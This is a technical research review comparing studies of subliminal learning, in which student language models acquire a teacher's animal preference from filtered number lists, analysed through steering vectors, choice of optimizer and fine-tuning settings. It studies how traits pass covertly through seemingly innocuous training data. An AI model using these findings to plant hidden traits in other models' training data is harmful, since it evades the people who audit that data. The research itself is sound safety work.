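If students learn the teacher vector, a preference for an animal should transfer only when its vector can make a model name that animal. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. For each animal, they added the teacher vector to untrained Qwen and recorded the highest rate at which the model named the animal. They also trained a student on lists from that animal's teacher and recorded how often the student named the animal.

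The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The peacock was an exception, because its vector steered the model strongly but the student had not learned the preference after the usual two passes over the lists. After ten passes, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

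With only sixteen animals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, by a standard approximation. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which makes a chance result less likely. In those tests, they excluded steering so strong that the model named the animal in 10% or more of its answers to questions such as which animal it likes least. Without that limit, a vector could score well by making the model name the animal regardless of the question.

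Feng and colleagues have since transferred two of the four preferences that failed. At rank 1, with a higher learning rate than cats or owls needed, students of rabbit and frog teachers strongly acquired the preference. Students of kangaroo teachers did too, although that preference had not transferred in the original study. Leopards still failed. The rabbit and frog results come from one student each, and Feng and colleagues counted how often the animal appeared in answers to two everyday requests rather than how often the student called it a favourite. Even so, a student may still learn a preference for an animal whose vector fails to steer the model. Together with the peacock result, these results suggest that steering predicts which preferences transfer easily under particular training settings.

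The correlation may also have a simpler cause, since a teacher with a stronger preference might both yield a better vector and write more effective lists. In small Pythia models, Tang and colleagues found that steering success was closely associated with transfer, but they could no longer detect the association after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Their teachers were fine-tuned, so the result may not hold for prompted ones. Blank and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing the 16 prompted teachers' own answers with their students' answers.

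### Why the vector does not carry over to another model

Blank and colleagues explain why preferences usually fail to pass between different models by distinguishing two kinds of effect that a steering vector has. A cat vector makes a model write about cats, and another model's cat vector should do much the same. A cat vector also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways that depend on the model. Filtering leaves only these accidental shifts in the number lists. A student with the same weights as the teacher can reduce its loss by learning the vector that caused them, but a different model's cat vector would shift the numbers differently.

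They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B with ten traits, four of them animals and six emotions. Each model received its own steering vector for a trait and then scored lists written by itself or by the other model. With L₀ for the average loss without steering and L₁ for the loss with it, their measure was

(L₀ − L₁) / L₀

A positive value means the vector helps the model predict the text. In the test on the cat teacher's numbers, for example, the fall from 0.727 to 0.682 is a reduction of about 6%.

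Each model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own lists. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, as the explanation requires. But they had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's unfiltered answers, in which the trait was openly visible. If the vectors share a general meaning across models, they should have improved those predictions. The test therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the effects on numbers are specific to a model than to the claim that the effects on ordinary text are shared.

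For two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of them trained to reason at length before answering, however, each version's vectors improved its predictions of the other's lists as well as its own. The gains were smaller for numbers than for ordinary text. The two versions probably link numbers to traits in more similar ways than Qwen and OLMo do, because they come from the same family.

The researchers also trained students on the other model's lists. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's favourite.

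| Teacher and student | Animal | Untrained student | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The falls look like drift, since dogs also became less common in Qwen's answers after other groups trained it on random numbers. The small rise for dogs in OLMo could be drift too, because the table has no student trained on neutral numbers to compare it with. Lists from the cat teacher built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model also did not pass the preference to four other sizes of Qwen2.5, where the changes ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

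Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, so Blank and colleagues' conclusion that it does not occur is too strong. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million number lists from a Qwen-based teacher that preferred cats. Before training, Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers. After training, it named them in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students trained on the same lists. The steering-vector account is consistent with a weak effect if the two models' number shifts overlap slightly, but it doesn't provide a way to predict how much they overlap.

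### Whether plain gradient descent is enough

Blank's group and the Chicago group disagree about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. Adam and its variant AdamW, which both groups used in their main experiments, also divide that change by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size.

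Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.001. Adam's first step moves both by about 0.01. If SGD's learning rate were raised enough to move the second weight by 0.01, the first would move by 1, which could ruin the model.

Blank and colleagues report that SGD failed to transfer a preference for cats in Qwen because a small share of the adapter's weights had very large gradients. These gradients dominated the updates and drowned out the weak signal along the teacher vector. SGD still failed when they adjusted its learning rate to reach about the same final loss as Adam. They conclude that language models need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam for subliminal learning.

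One of their experiments suggests a narrower conclusion, that training does not have to adapt to each weight as long as something limits the few that would otherwise dominate. They froze the 10% of weights with the smallest Adam scaling factors, which are the ones with the largest gradients, and trained the rest with the same fixed scale, which is plain SGD on 90% of the adapter. The preference still transferred.

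Nief and colleagues, by contrast, found that SGD transferred preferences in Qwen about as well as AdamW did, with similar training loss. Blank and colleagues cite this as concurrent work but say they could not reproduce it using the Chicago setting. The two groups' main experiments differed in several ways.

| Setting for Qwen2.5-7B | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α for a rank-8 adapter | 32 | 8 |
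| Factor α/r | 4 | 1 |
| AdamW learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Passes over 10,000 lists | 2 | 3 |
| Untrained model's rate for cats | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Rank-8 cat student's rate | 67.7% | 39.0% |

The factor α/r matters more for SGD than for AdamW. Write s for α/r, a for the numbers Ax that A passes to B, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. B starts at zero and its gradient is sga′, so the first SGD step changes the output by

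−ηs²‖a‖²g

where η is the learning rate. One factor s comes from the gradient and the other from the adapter's formula. Adam's rescaling removes the first of these, so its step grows only in proportion to s. At the same SGD learning rate, a first step with α at 32 is therefore 16 times as large as one with α at 8, other things being equal. A learning rate that works in one group's set-up may fail in the other's.

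The difference in baselines is harder to explain, because both groups asked the same model the same kind of questions. Scoring may account for some of it, since the Chicago group searches for the string "cat", which also occurs in words such as "dedicated", while Blank and colleagues count answers that name the animal. Relative to each group's own baseline, the log-odds ratio is 4.6 for Blank's cat students and 1.8 for Chicago's. This gap is larger than the target rates suggest, but part of it may come from the difference in baselines.

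Later experiments show that SGD can transfer preferences. Tang and colleagues did this in a small Pythia model, with both adapters and full fine-tuning, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. Feng and colleagues did it in Qwen with a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times the rate they used for AdamW. SGD worked for them with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of updates, while AdamW worked even with the repeated lists.

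That does not explain how the Chicago group succeeded with SGD on only 10,000 lists. Its lists may have been unusually favourable, since results vary so much with the dataset seed. Feng and colleagues point out that the lists Blank's group released were generated with shared random seeds. If the teacher used the same random draws for many requests, those lists contain less independent information than 10,000 separately sampled ones. Running SGD at several learning rates on both groups' lists would show whether the data or the settings explain the different results.

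### Llama, full fine-tuning and longer training

The second conflict concerns Llama 3.1 8B. Blank and colleagues report that Llama students trained with adapters and an adaptive optimizer picked up the teacher's preferences. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer of preferences for cats, eagles or wolves in the same model, whatever the adapter rank.

The settings are again the most likely cause, since two other groups obtained transfer in this model with different settings. The choice of animals may also matter, because Blank and colleagues tested many more than three and found that some of the vectors could not steer Llama. Nief and colleagues tested only three preferences with one set of settings, so their failure to obtain transfer should not be taken as evidence that Llama is immune.

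The two groups agree that full fine-tuning does not pass on the preference at this scale. Blank and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and it did not raise the preference above the untrained model's in any of them. They suggest that full fine-tuning learns the vector too weakly to affect the answers. Their experiments with steered teachers support this explanation. Students fully fine-tuned on 100,000 lists from a teacher with a steering vector did pick up its style, though less often than students with adapters. The fully fine-tuned students' cosine similarity to the vector exceeded 0.3 for every trait.

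Full fine-tuning can pass on a preference with far fewer lists if the steering vector is strong enough. Feng and colleagues repeated Morgulis and Hewitt's method with 10,000 lists per teacher, and fully fine-tuned students acquired preferences for owls, cats and dogs. Students with adapters acquired about equally strong preferences at every rank from 1 to 256. At a similar scale, lists from a prompted teacher had transferred little at the highest ranks or with full fine-tuning. This suggests that such training can pick up a teacher's preference, but that the signal in the prompted teacher's lists was too weak.

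Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen, and that they have no principled explanation for why the large-gradient weights need restraining. In the abstract of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* on the conference's website, they write that a single steering vector mediates subliminal learning, but the full paper's wording, "primarily mediated", fits the results better. Transfer was also much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen.

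They also report "less salient results" when they trained Qwen for ten passes over the lists instead of two. But the peacock student needed ten passes to acquire its preference at all. Two passes may therefore suit cats but be too few for peacocks. If so, using a single stopping point for all 16 animals would make some preferences look harder to transfer than they are. Measuring each student's vector and answers throughout training would show whether the vector fades after two passes or whether later changes in the student mask it.
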